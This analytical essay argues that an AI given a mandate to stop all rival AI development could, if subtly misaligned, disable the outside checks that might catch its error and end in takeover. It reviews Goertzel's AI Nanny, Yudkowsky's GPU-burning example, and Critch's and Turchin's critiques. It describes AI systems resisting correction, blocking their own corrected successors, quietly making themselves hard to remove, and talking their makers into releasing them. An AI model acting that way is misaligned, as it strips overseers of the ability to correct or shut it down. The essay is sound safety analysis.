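# A Subtly Misaligned AI With a Mandate to Stop All Rival AI Development

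## The mandate and the argument against it

A mandate to suppress rival AI is the task, resources and authority that an AI system receives to prevent anyone else from building a comparable or stronger one. Proposals for such a mandate come from people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual work at least as well as a human, and about superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. The AI that carries out the mandate is the executor. Its operators are the people or institution that give it the mandate and expect to supervise it. A rival is any AI project or system the mandate covers, including careful and well-meaning ones.

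One objection to these plans is that a small fault in the executor's goals could last long enough to end in takeover, in which an AI gains control that humans can no longer reverse. When an ordinary AI product has a small fault, someone outside the company often finds it, such as a competitor, a regulator or a customer who lost money. But the executor's job is to shut down some of those outsiders.

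### What the executor would do

In practice, finding rival projects means finding hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extreme AI risk, has drafted a treaty under which governments would do this. A core goal of the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is to monitor every data centre able to train a superintelligence, which requires locating the AI chips that already exist. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) reviewed the inputs to AI that a global authority might control and identified chip factories as the rarest, with about 200 in the world when they wrote. But closing the factories would work only indirectly, because the computers already sold may be enough to build AGI. An effective search therefore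 has to extend into existing buildings, many of them belonging to people who have done nothing wrong.

An AI could stop rival projects by gentle or harsh means. Turchin and colleagues imagine a first AI that wins its position through commercial success, or by negotiating so well that states join voluntarily. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), an essay against such plans, the AI researcher Andrew Critch lists harsher methods: hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck AI hardware, flooding the media with campaigns that get competitors legally shut down, or demonstrating one of these powers and then making threats.

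Keeping the projects stopped takes longest, because destroying hardware doesn't erase the knowledge of how to build AI. Turchin and colleagues expect that even after a worldwide attack on electronics, a recovering civilisation would probably face the same problem again. They also cite Daniel Dewey's distinction between a proactive AI, which prevents other AIs from arising (by preemptive war if need be), and a reactive one, which lets them arise and limits the danger. An AI with this mandate is proactive, as is Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a guardian somewhat more intelligent than humans, with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots.

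### Why anyone proposes it

Most safety research is what Turchin and colleagues call local, meaning that it concerns how to make one particular AI safe. Even a perfect local solution leaves everyone else free to build a dangerous AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, illustrates this with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, with the red ones good for humanity and the black ones ruinous, and dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. In this analogy, chess programs and voice assistants are low cards, and so is a safe but modest AGI unless someone uses it to change the deck.

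Critch had heard the resulting argument from dozens of people and wrote it out to refute it. The argument is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care, and that if the first group to succeed lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. The first group should therefore use its own AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, except that he thinks the world, not the first group, lets the other projects run. He rejects the conclusion, arguing that a company close to AGI will have startling capabilities to show influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the field.

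According to a commenter under the essay, people who think the United Nations or "humanity" can be persuaded to act seldom favour unilateral force, and people who favour force have mostly given up on persuasion. Some hope to combine the two. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expresses the hope that the first people who talk with a superhuman AGI will be frightened into declaring a global moratorium, sharing the benefits, and using their AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Time pressure strengthens the case for a ban, because a rogue AI may act before it is likely to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects to be deleted may attempt a takeover even at poor odds.

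### Pivotal acts and standing mandates

Much of this debate uses the term "pivotal act" for an action, usually taken with a powerful AI, that greatly and lastingly improves the odds of a good outcome. Arbital defines it by its "large positive difference a billion years later" and keeps the definition strict because researchers are tempted to stretch it to cover whatever they already work on. Curing cancer does not qualify, and neither does raising the chance of a good superintelligence from 50 to 51 percent, though that would be highly desirable. Preventing all hostile superintelligences does qualify, and the entry describes this as a job for a "limited Task AGI", an AI that performs particular large tasks and leaves the rest of the future alone.

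"Pivotal" once covered disasters too. Researchers kept finding that they had no crisp term for the winning moves alone, so by late 2021 they had narrowed the word to good events that guarantee a win or make one drastically more likely. The bad ones are now called "existential catastrophes". In Arbital's card analogy, a joker that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace is enormously significant but "not necessarily good". Whether suppressing all rivals was a pivotal act therefore depends on how it turned out, and calling the plan one in advance assumes that the AI carrying it out works as intended.

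A single act also differs from a standing mandate, which runs until somebody revokes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an act is burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI. Once that is done, the executor could in principle switch off. In practice, though, a single act tends to turn into a standing mandate. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes people who apply the term to anything that delays AGI by some years or decades. According to a reply beneath it, a delay can count if a second plan makes use of the time (six years are enough if the plan needs six), or if the delay can last as long as necessary, which would make it a standing mandate.

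Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes an alternative in which several states and companies each build part of an "immune system", including devices that disable any machine that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky answered by asking who would run those devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter added that people could not do most of this monitoring, so computers would have to do it, using detection methods that nobody yet has. Dividing the authority does not remove the need for an AI that watches everybody, though it may leave more parties able to object to what that AI does.

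### An executor that is almost right

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call an AI aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. An AI is subtly misaligned if the executor's goals differ from the intended ones by too little for tests before deployment to detect. One source of subtle misalignment is the proxy objective, the measurable goal an AI is given in place of what its designers want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another source is training that generalises badly. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned the goal of collecting keys, and when it was later placed among many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

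The argument requires neither a hostile AI nor malicious operators. An openly hostile system would probably fail its tests, and one that hid its hostility would raise the separate problem of deliberate deception. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish a takeover catastrophe, in which a misaligned AGI disempowers humanity, from a misuse catastrophe, in which people use an AGI to dominate everyone else. Misuse of this kind depends on fairly good alignment, because the AGI has to follow its operators' orders. If the AI carrying out the mandate is subtly misaligned, even decent operators may get something they did not ask for.

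### The argument in five steps

1. The executor's goals may differ slightly from the ones its operators intended.
2. Tests before deployment remove gross faults more reliably than subtle ones.
3. Parties outside the executor and its operators provide a second chance to catch what the tests missed.
4. The mandate has the executor remove or subdue those parties.
5. The error then persists, backed by great power, and can end in takeover.

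In support of the first step, MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites researchers' "extremely limited understanding" of which goals frontier systems develop in training. Even Thorstad, a sceptic about takeover, accepts that some wrong goals may arise and escape detection, but he disputes the size of the error. An AI that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned by the usual definitions, but nobody would worry about it. He argues that a takeover would be likely only if an AI gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valued some other goal so much that an attainable amount of it outweighed the harm. The argument against the mandate therefore depends on an error that looks small in testing and becomes large when the executor acts on it worldwide.

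One problem with testing is timing. Thompson's *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) says that without insight into an AI's inner reasoning, people are unlikely to learn until after deployment whether it pursues the right intermediate goals. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, describes a hypothetical system with the broad mission to improve AI research. At first it brings clear gains, such as training at a third of the cost. But it may be in the system's interest to stay within expected bounds while it gradually makes itself hard to remove from the company's infrastructure. That example involves scheming, which subtle misalignment does not require, but a subtly misaligned system that was not scheming would have an equally good early record.

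The third step concerns external checks, which are parties outside the executor and its operators that can detect, resist or correct the executor's errors. Four kinds matter most. Rival developers have the skill to recognise a fault and a commercial motive to publish it. Another AI of similar ability can examine work that is too fast or too intricate for people to check. Governments can inspect, forbid and use force. Victims know from direct experience that something has gone wrong.

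In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a thought experiment about the second kind. Suppose each new AGI has a ten percent chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of surviving. If many coexist, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may survive as members of a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hold this view tentatively, since a long war among many AIs could also destroy humanity. That danger is a reasonable starting point for defending a mandate.

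### How the mandate weakens the checks

The mandate covers all rival developers, so a competent, honest laboratory that might have exposed the AI's misalignment loses its hardware along with the reckless ones. Its staff can then no longer investigate anything at the same level. This follows from the mandate's terms, whatever the AI's goals are.

It also leaves no comparable AI against which to test the executor. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of when the first AGI ends up alone. Let *A* be the time the first AGI needs to plan and carry out an attack, *D* the time a second one needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the second one's lag behind the first. The first AGI ends up alone whenever *A* < *L* + *D*. If the three times vary around averages of 6 for attack, 3 for defence and 60 for the lag, this outcome is all but certain. With an average attack time of 30 and an average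 lag of 15, its probability drops to about 0.003. An effective mandate stops the second AGI from ever starting, which makes *L* unlimited, so the first AGI ends up alone however long its attack takes.

Breaking into foreign networks, gathering computing power and disabling other people's machines would be grounds for immediately shutting down most AI systems, but the executor appears to be doing its duty when it does these things. Turchin and colleagues observe that the military infrastructure a first AI uses to prevent other AIs would also prevent people and governments from switching it off. Operators watching that infrastructure grow cannot easily tell which purpose it serves. Governments and victims face the same difficulty, because a state that refuses inspection after noticing a fault in the executor behaves much like a state that is hiding a data centre.

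The operators remain, and they are an important check if the executor has corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by its operators. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Nate Soares*, say their name for this research problem dates to a 2014 paper. A fully corrigible executor would let its operators repair any error they found, but they would still have to find it, with fewer outsiders left to tell them about it.

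### Instrumental convergence

The last step relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means, such as gaining resources, self-preservation and removing opponents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the standard example that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it no longer exists, so survival helps with that errand and almost any other. Keeping its current goal helps a machine in the same way. If its makers change its goal from maximising paperclips to minimising them, there will be fewer paperclips, so a machine that reasons from its current goal has a reason to prevent the change. An executor with a slightly wrong goal likewise has a reason to prevent even a small correction.

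Thorstad argues that power could help with most goals without most agents pursuing it, and that agents could pursue some power without going as far as permanently disempowering humanity. He would find money useful, for example, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the related objection that moderate power usually serves a goal as well as extreme power does. They reply that this applies better to closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, than to open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure. A standing mandate to prevent all rival AI everywhere is open-ended, though a mandate for a single act need not be. Thorstad finds the path to disempowerment implausible, but the mandate shortens it, because the operators hand over much of the power at the outset and the executor only has to keep it. Tarsney doubts that convergence predicts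 much in general, but thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

### Empirical and conceptual steps

Steps 1 and 2 are mainly empirical. On a broad definition of misalignment, it is nearly true by definition that some gap between intended and actual goals will exist, but only work with real systems can settle how large the gap is and how often testers miss it. The core of step 3 is conceptual, since independent observers add chances of detection, but whether they use those chances well is an empirical question. Step 4 follows from the mandate itself for rival developers, while for governments and victims it depends on how much freedom the executor leaves them.

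Step 5 combines the two. Tarsney can prove results about idealised agents that maximise expected utility, but nobody knows how closely a real executor would resemble one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

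## The AI Nanny: Goertzel's proposal of 2011

The AI Nanny is an early and unusually specific design for an executor. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a mildly superhuman AI that would protect people from their own technology for up to 200 years while they worked out how to create superintelligence safely. Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted superintelligence to arrive, disliked his own proposal. He ends the essay by asking for more thought about nannies and their alternatives, not for anyone to build one.

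Goertzel wanted to delay the Singularity, which the philosopher David Chalmers defines in *The Singularity* as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Chalmers expects superintelligence within centuries unless something prevents it. A "motivational defeater", such as a decision not to build successors, might do so. Goertzel's journal paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) argues that a nanny is one plausible way for such a defeater to arise. The paper allows for a nanny that holds off the Singularity forever, whereas the essay describes a temporary one.

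### Powers and goals

The nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, a gap that Goertzel considered not too dramatic. Besides its worldwide surveillance and its army of robots, it would have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in people's homes. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals. Goertzel's sketch includes seven:

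1. A strong inhibition against modifying its preprogrammed goals, so that it doesn't drift into goals of its own.
2. A strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its general intelligence. Slow change remains possible. If one could measure intelligence on a simple scale, growth of 1 percent a year would multiply it by about seven over 200 years.
3. A mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel chose the number for convenience.
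4. A mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of common goods such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. A mandate to stop people from developing technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. This covers rival AI and much else besides.
6. A strong inhibition against doing things whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance.
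7. A mandate to keep an open mind when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it may be misinterpreting its original goals.

The design uses the rule about majorities and the instruction to listen in place of external checks, but the nanny applies both itself. It predicts what people would oppose, and it decides which people are thoughtful and whether they have a point.

### The five premises

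Goertzel's argument has five premises. Nobody can practically halt the exponential advance of technology. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Humans also become less able to monitor what everyone is developing and to head off disasters. Building a nanny is much easier than building something that would very probably launch a good Singularity. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable. He calls the last premise a value judgement and the others empirical claims that are likely but not certain. He concludes that trying to build a nanny is probably a good idea.

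The premises about technology and human weakness support having some powerful guardian, but they have no bearing on whether its goals would be right. For that, Goertzel relies on the claim that a nanny is comparatively easy to build. Even if this is true, a nanny could still be too hard to build with the right goals, because he is comparing it with something he says "nobody has any idea" how to make. The premise against permanent restrictions explains why the nanny has a deadline, but the deadline works only if the nanny keeps to it.

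### A nanny that reads "threaten" too broadly

The wiki entry *Nanny AI* describes the nanny's mandate over technology as preventing any development that would "hinder it". This is broader than Goertzel's "threaten", since plenty of inventions might hinder the nanny a little without endangering its work. A reader could easily miss the difference, and so could an executor of the mandate.

Suppose the designers want the nanny to block a technology only if it has at least a 10 percent chance of seriously disrupting the nanny's other work, but the finished nanny blocks anything above 1 percent. In test cases before launch, it blocks a home-built superintelligence and an engineered plague, which are far above both thresholds, and allows a new tractor and a malaria vaccine, which are far below both. These are the answers the designers wanted, so the nanny passes.

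The two thresholds give different results only for inventions whose risk is between 1 and 10 percent. These might include software for reading the nanny's reasoning, which an enemy could use to look for weaknesses, and a small research AI for studying how to make larger ones safe. The nanny's mistake affects few inventions, but they include the ones people would need to discover it.

After ten years, researchers might work out the error anyway from the pattern of refusals and design a replacement with the right threshold. The replacement would have to be about as capable as the nanny to do the job. It would also end the nanny's ability to pursue its goals, which is a threat under both the 10 percent rule and the 1 percent rule. So the nanny would have grounds to block its corrected successor even if it read "threaten" exactly as intended.

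This problem applies to any mandate against comparable AI, because a repaired version of the executor would be comparable and so count as a rival. The designers could exempt successors that the operators approve. But the executor would then have to tell real approval from forged or coerced approval, and whoever controlled the approval process could replace the executor with something worse.

The researchers' best hope is to persuade the nanny that it has misunderstood its goals. If it agrees, it can start using the 10 percent threshold without any change to its programming. Goertzel's instruction to listen could therefore help correct some mistakes. However, the nanny judges the researchers with the same faulty understanding that they are trying to correct. It may see people who ask it to relax its controls on AI as reckless, and some of them probably will be. The instruction also does not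 help if the designers wrote "1 percent" into the goals by accident, because the nanny is then interpreting its goals correctly, and its inhibition against changing them preserves the mistake.

The rule about majorities is unlikely to help much. Most people have no opinion about software for inspecting an AI's reasoning, and even if 55 percent objected to banning it, the nanny might not count that as a strong majority.

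The duty to hand over control gives the nanny a reason to allow some research towards a successor, since banning all of it would make the handover impossible. A nanny that takes all its goals seriously should therefore allow some, but it can delay this for a long time. Goertzel's wording, "within 200 years", permits a handover in year 20. Yet if people learned to build a friendly superintelligence after only 20 years, he accepts that they would have to wait another 180, and he recommends patience. His own essay has shifted from "within 200 years" to "after 200 years". If people still don't know how to launch a good Singularity at the deadline, he suggests running the nanny for a couple of hundred years more. In this example, the nanny's own ban may be the reason they don't know. It could then keep control indefinitely, with nobody able to reverse it, and still be following its instructions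 as it interprets them.

### Goertzel's replies

Goertzel had discussed the idea with many people and answers their complaints. Some worried that the nanny would abandon its goals and become a selfish dictator. He replies that the saying about absolute power corrupting is about human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them. This answers the complaint well, but stable goals make subtle misalignment worse, because the nanny would also keep any flaws in them.

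Goertzel responds to a critic who points out that nobody can specify the goals precisely, that the nanny may come to interpret them in unintended ways, and that it won't let anyone adjust them afterwards. He calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He points to the instruction to be open-minded, but concedes that the nanny might misinterpret that too and closed-mindedly misapply its other goals. He says that a nanny would carry risks and that people should get a feel for how it behaves before giving it too much power. He sees the question as whether a nanny would be better than the alternatives.

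A gradual start would catch some errors, but it would be less likely to catch one like the error about "threaten", because a nanny tested in one city or industry would meet few borderline inventions. The nanny also wouldn't yet have the power to stop its makers from replacing it, so the trial couldn't show how it would behave once it had that power.

Another complaint drew on the "basic AI drives" of the researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel admired Omohundro's paper but thought its arguments were mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI competing for survival against others of similar intelligence and strength. The nanny would have no such competitors, because it would be smarter and more powerful than any human, and one of its goals would be to stay that way for 200 years. The argument would apply only if somebody got past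 the nanny's defences and built a comparable AI, or if the nanny met alien minds.

Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on competition. A lack of competitors might well spare the nanny an arms race, but an AI with no equals still has a reason to resist shutdown. Goertzel also gives the nanny power at the start and makes staying dominant one of its goals, which avoids the question of whether it would come to want power. His exception for a comparable AI that gets past the defences includes a corrected successor, so by his own account Omohundro's argument would apply when somebody tried to replace the nanny with a better one.

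Goertzel answers "Oops" to a critic who asks what happens if somebody notices a fatal flaw soon after launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

One way to undo it would be a secret override that makes the nanny obey its developers. Goertzel discusses this only as a danger, because the developers could use it to rule everyone else. He thinks fear would discourage them, since anyone who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password. He adds that an open, international and democratic project would make such abuse less likely. These are reasonable precautions against misuse, but they also discourage the developers from keeping a way to correct the nanny. The essay does not propose a safer override that many parties would have to agree to use.

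Even an official override might fail. In a later forum debate about pivotal acts, a commenter argued that an AI able to disrupt the plans of every other AI laboratory should also be able to disrupt its makers' plans, and that this includes complete control of the computers it runs on. Another participant took this to mean that an AI that can get around the defences of all the big laboratories can probably get around its makers' defences too. A nanny with good corrigibility would still leave its makers' plans alone, but Goertzel's nanny has a reason to interfere as soon as those plans include a replacement.

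Goertzel's reply to people who doubt that an AGI could be turned into a nanny is that it depends on the design. He thinks it should be fairly easy with systems whose goals are written out explicitly, like the ones he was working on. It would be harder with a system modelled closely on the human brain, because its designers might not understand well how it represents things. He expected the explicit kind to come first. By that test, today's leading systems would be hard to make into nannies, because their goals come from training instead of being written out.

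### Whether the alternatives are worse

Goertzel's case for an AI nanny rests on comparing it with the alternatives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested giving up only the most dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubts that anyone could enforce this without a nanny, since regulators are slow and destructive technology keeps getting cheaper. The technologist Bill Joy and the environmentalist Bill McKibben wanted to give up much more. Goertzel replies that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see this as an opportunity rather than an example to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to build a superintelligence that stays friendly while it redesigns itself, which Goertzel considers far beyond foreseeable science. Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, expected machines to replace humanity and encouraged people to see this as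 desirable.

Goertzel compares an AI nanny to government, which he finds offensive but necessary. The comparison leaves out that neighbours, courts, voters and rebels can check governments, and that people have replaced many bad ones. The nanny would be more like a single world government that no one could remove.

The comparison with the alternatives also leaves out timing. People who decide against a nanny this year can still build one next year if things get worse, but they may be unable to undo the launch of a faulty one. Goertzel could fairly answer that waiting is dangerous too, because somebody may release a plague or an unsafe superintelligence in the meantime. Which danger is greater depends on how likely such a catastrophe is each year and how quickly further work would reduce the chance of a serious fault in the nanny, neither of which Goertzel estimates.

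### How much easier a nanny would be

According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the premise that a nanny is comparatively easy to build, arguing that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a fully friendly AI. Goertzel had already heard a stronger claim, that a nanny would be harder to build than a friendly AI, and he found it wholly implausible. He saw keeping an AI's goals stable while it makes itself vastly more intelligent as a deep philosophical and technical problem, and a nanny as "merely" a very difficult engineering project. A commenter on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* agreed that a nanny would probably require less understanding, but also agreed with Anissimov, a fellow futurist, that Goertzel was too sure he could design one that worked.

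The nanny avoids one hard problem because it isn't supposed to redesign itself quickly. But it still has to understand what counts as a threat, what people would object to if they were well informed, and when a critic is being thoughtful, and it can make mistakes about human values in any of these judgments. When someone asked how the nanny would notice a person building something smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. If that comparison is right, the same gap in intelligence would make it hard for the humans overseeing the nanny to notice its mistakes.

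### Turchin's AI police

Alexey Turchin accepted the objection and tried to design a nanny without general intelligence. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large system that relies on stored knowledge, possibly run by a digital copy of a human mind, an "AI king". The third is AI police, a net of narrow AIs that each do a limited job. The highest is Goertzel's superhuman nanny, which they think would be as hard to control as any other strong AI. They hope for a "Goldilocks' path" on which the system is strong enough to control research and weak enough for people to control it. They also suggest building the nanny from opaque neural networks so that it can't easily improve itself. This would also make it harder for people to find a subtle fault.

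*Narrow AI Nanny* develops the police idea. The system would identify everyone capable of banned research, install monitoring in every suitable laboratory and look for early signs of danger. The model for this is predictive policing in New Orleans, where the police used Palantir software to identify potential criminals from their social networks.

The police would first need worldwide authority, which Turchin thinks would most likely come from the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower. The service could use narrow AI to learn where its enemies' weapons are and how to disable them. The advantage might last no more than a year, and a government that overestimated it could start a world war. Turchin describes this plan as logical for a hypothetical rational agent but doesn't recommend it. He would prefer countries to set up a committee at the United Nations peacefully, although he thinks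 it too would need AI police.

Narrow AI deals with part of the problem. A police system that flags too many research projects has the same fault as a nanny that interprets "threaten" too broadly, but it has no long-term plans that would give it a reason to resist correction, so its operators can retrain it. However, they have to notice the fault and want to fix it, and Turchin worries that a centralised system would have a "blind spot in its center", where nobody watches the people in charge. He also thinks a world government might become corrupt or totalitarian. He tentatively suggests having no centre and making everyone's activities visible to everyone else, which would let outsiders check the police to some extent.

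He adds that, once the police are in place, a world government that never moved beyond narrow AI might fail to foresee new dangers, and one that adopted more advanced AI would still have to solve the problem of controlling it.

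## The AI that burns all GPUs: Yudkowsky's example and the dispute over it

Goertzel's nanny would govern for up to 200 years, so a fault in its goals could do damage for that long. An executor that did one large job and then stopped might be safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gives the example of an AI that destroys every GPU in the world. He uses it to show how much power such a job would take, and does not advocate doing it.

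### The limited task AI

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes the kind of AI that would do the job. It follows a series of orders from people, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "genie", as opposed to a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. Goertzel's nanny is close to a Sovereign, because it would decide for itself how to serve its goals. According to a commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a 2025 critique of MIRI's early plans, MIRI switched around 2016 from trying to design a Sovereign to trying to design a limited, corrigible AI that would stabilise the world while people worked on the harder problem. Other commenters doubt that MIRI ever firmly planned to build either one itself.

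Arbital gives four reasons why a task AI might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users what they meant, before or during the job. It needs only enough power for the job, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its job also ends, so an AI told to paint one car pink should paint one car and stop. Finally, its designers have less to explain, because a safe description of "cure cancer" is hard to write but probably easier than a description of everything people value. Arbital suggests that these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

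Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, applies similar thinking to choosing the AI's task. He argues that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. He judges a plan's danger by what the AI has to think about, not by how alarming the plan looks from outside. By that measure, a plan to wreck machinery could be safer than a quiet plan that requires the AI to study human psychology. He also wants dangerous kinds of thinking to be rare inside the AI. For instance, it should need the programmers' permission each time it searches for strategies across every field at once.

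These limits help with some subtle errors more than others. Arbital acknowledges that asking the users works only if the AI recognises that an order is ambiguous. An AI that is confidently wrong about which machines its order covers has no reason to ask. Giving the AI a single task that ends is no safeguard if the task becomes a standing mandate.

In a discussion under the Arbital entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the limits were worth imposing, because people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He preferred an AI that predicts what its users would tell it to do, and he expected its wrong predictions to be mostly harmless. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be much harder to build than a task AI. One disadvantage of the task AI, acknowledged on Arbital, is that its users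 face temptation for as long as they can give it orders.

### Why the act has to be so powerful

Yudkowsky makes his fullest argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He argues that if all the large developers hold back, they only postpone this deadline, unless hardware and software progress stops across the whole Earth.

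Yudkowsky argues that a safe AI that does very little, which he compares to a sponge, would not help. While only a few developers have AGI, he thinks one of them must use it to do something big enough to stop the rest. In a 2021 dialogue with AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said this period might last three months to two years at best.

Yudkowsky uses "burn all GPUs" to indicate how big the act must be. In the 2021 version, the AI builds self-copying microscopic machines and releases them into the open air to melt GPUs and nothing else. He calls this a mild overestimate of the power required. He also considers it a poor plan, because the machines would have to work in an extremely complicated environment and their designers would need to get far too many details right. He told Ngo that he had a more manageable act in mind, but left it unnamed because he thought it, too, was outside what people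 were politically willing to discuss. The GPU example lets him talk about scale and assure anyone who is outraged that he doesn't plan to do it, but critics can examine only the example, not the act he had in mind.

Many people have looked for a weaker act that an AI could perform without being clever enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky says flatly that none exists. He argues that if the act needed so little intelligence, people could already do it, but they can't, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who would try. An AI that succeeded would therefore have to find strategies its makers could not have found. He grants that an AI posting well-argued science on Twitter would be "cool", but it would not stop anybody. In a comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one person remembers suggesting at MIRI that an AI might make billions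 of dollars, and being told that the act had to be much bigger.

Ngo suggested having the AI speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than designing tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He was more interested in an AI that only proved theorems. He said this would immediately become the obvious line of research if proofs alone could save the world.

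The search for a weak act has gone badly, which is some evidence that none exists. But Yudkowsky considers each act alone and asks whether it would stop everybody. His argument doesn't rule out that several modest uses of AI, together with laws and agreements between companies, could do what none of them could do separately.

If he is right, the executor cannot be "passively safe", meaning too weak to do serious harm even if its goals are wrong. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively prevent it. A company can survive many faults in a chatbot because the chatbot can't do much, but the safety of an AI that can find and destroy every GPU on Earth depends on its goals and on whoever can still interfere.

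### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which alignment ideas succeed. But he says they need to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time an AI runs at a level where a misaligned one would kill everyone. His examples include any AI that is able and allowed to build nanotechnology, which describes the GPU burner.

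Developers can practise on weaker systems, but they then have to hope that what those systems learned in safe conditions will carry over to dangerous conditions, which may be very different. They also can't rehearse the act itself, because, as Yudkowsky remarks, nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs before people notice. Those people might stop a faulty AI, but the planners would see them as an obstacle whether or not the AI was faulty.

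In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can still learn useful things from earlier failures. They can study small models of misalignment and test their understanding of how existing systems work internally. He also expects AI to improve gradually, so that any AI able to design nanotechnology will come after others that did slightly less impressive things. But he worries that companies will be able to sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to learn these lessons in time.

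Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that performed the act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he says that if anyone survives, alignment has been solved. His argument is mainly about avoiding extinction, and an executor that met his standard could still have a subtle error. It could burn the GPUs, leave everybody alive and then refuse ever to give up control.

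### Critch's objections

Much of Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022) concerns what happens before anyone uses the AI. He only briefly raises his most relevant objection to the act itself. He writes that invading other people's property to destroy their hardware is risky enough, and that using an AGI adds new uncertainties because it "could be deceptive or otherwise misaligned with humanity in ways that we don't understand".

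This objection exposes a gap in the argument he is attacking. That argument applies to a group that *believes* it can safely give its AGI instructions, and a group with a subtly misaligned AGI would believe this too. One commenter added that an AI might say "you need to let me out so I can stop the bad AI companies" to persuade its makers to release it. Another replied that if an AI can argue about world strategy, its makers have either built something far too capable to be safe or already solved alignment for a limited system. Even if that is right, the makers would still have to find out which of the two they had done.

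Critch also expects the plan to make both the team and its competitors rush. A team that has prepared for years to stop everyone else will feel pressure to use its technology before competitors can defend themselves or shut the team down. Those competitors will hurry too, because they know or suspect what the team intends. An obvious way for the team to save time is to cut testing short, but longer testing might have caught a subtle error.

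He also predicts trouble inside the team. New employees who question the plan may seem like outsiders, or like people who care too much about outside politics. If they leave or keep quiet, the project loses some of the people most likely to ask whether the executor is ready. This would weaken the operators' oversight before the executor disabled any GPUs.

*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* gives a sharper version of this objection. Some safety problems are "illegible", or hard for people to see and understand, and a small team has little chance of finding all of them in time. A careful team will never be confident enough to launch, which makes the plan pointless, and launching anyway would be reckless. The essay is about MIRI's plan of around 2013, but the same dilemma applies to any small group that wants to use an AI against all the others.

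### After the GPUs are gone

A commenter on Critch's argument asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy and that countries would rebuild the chip factories. The AI would need to be able to defeat all their armed forces, and the team would then have to replace or control the governments. The commenter doubted that an AI that could do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully friendly one.

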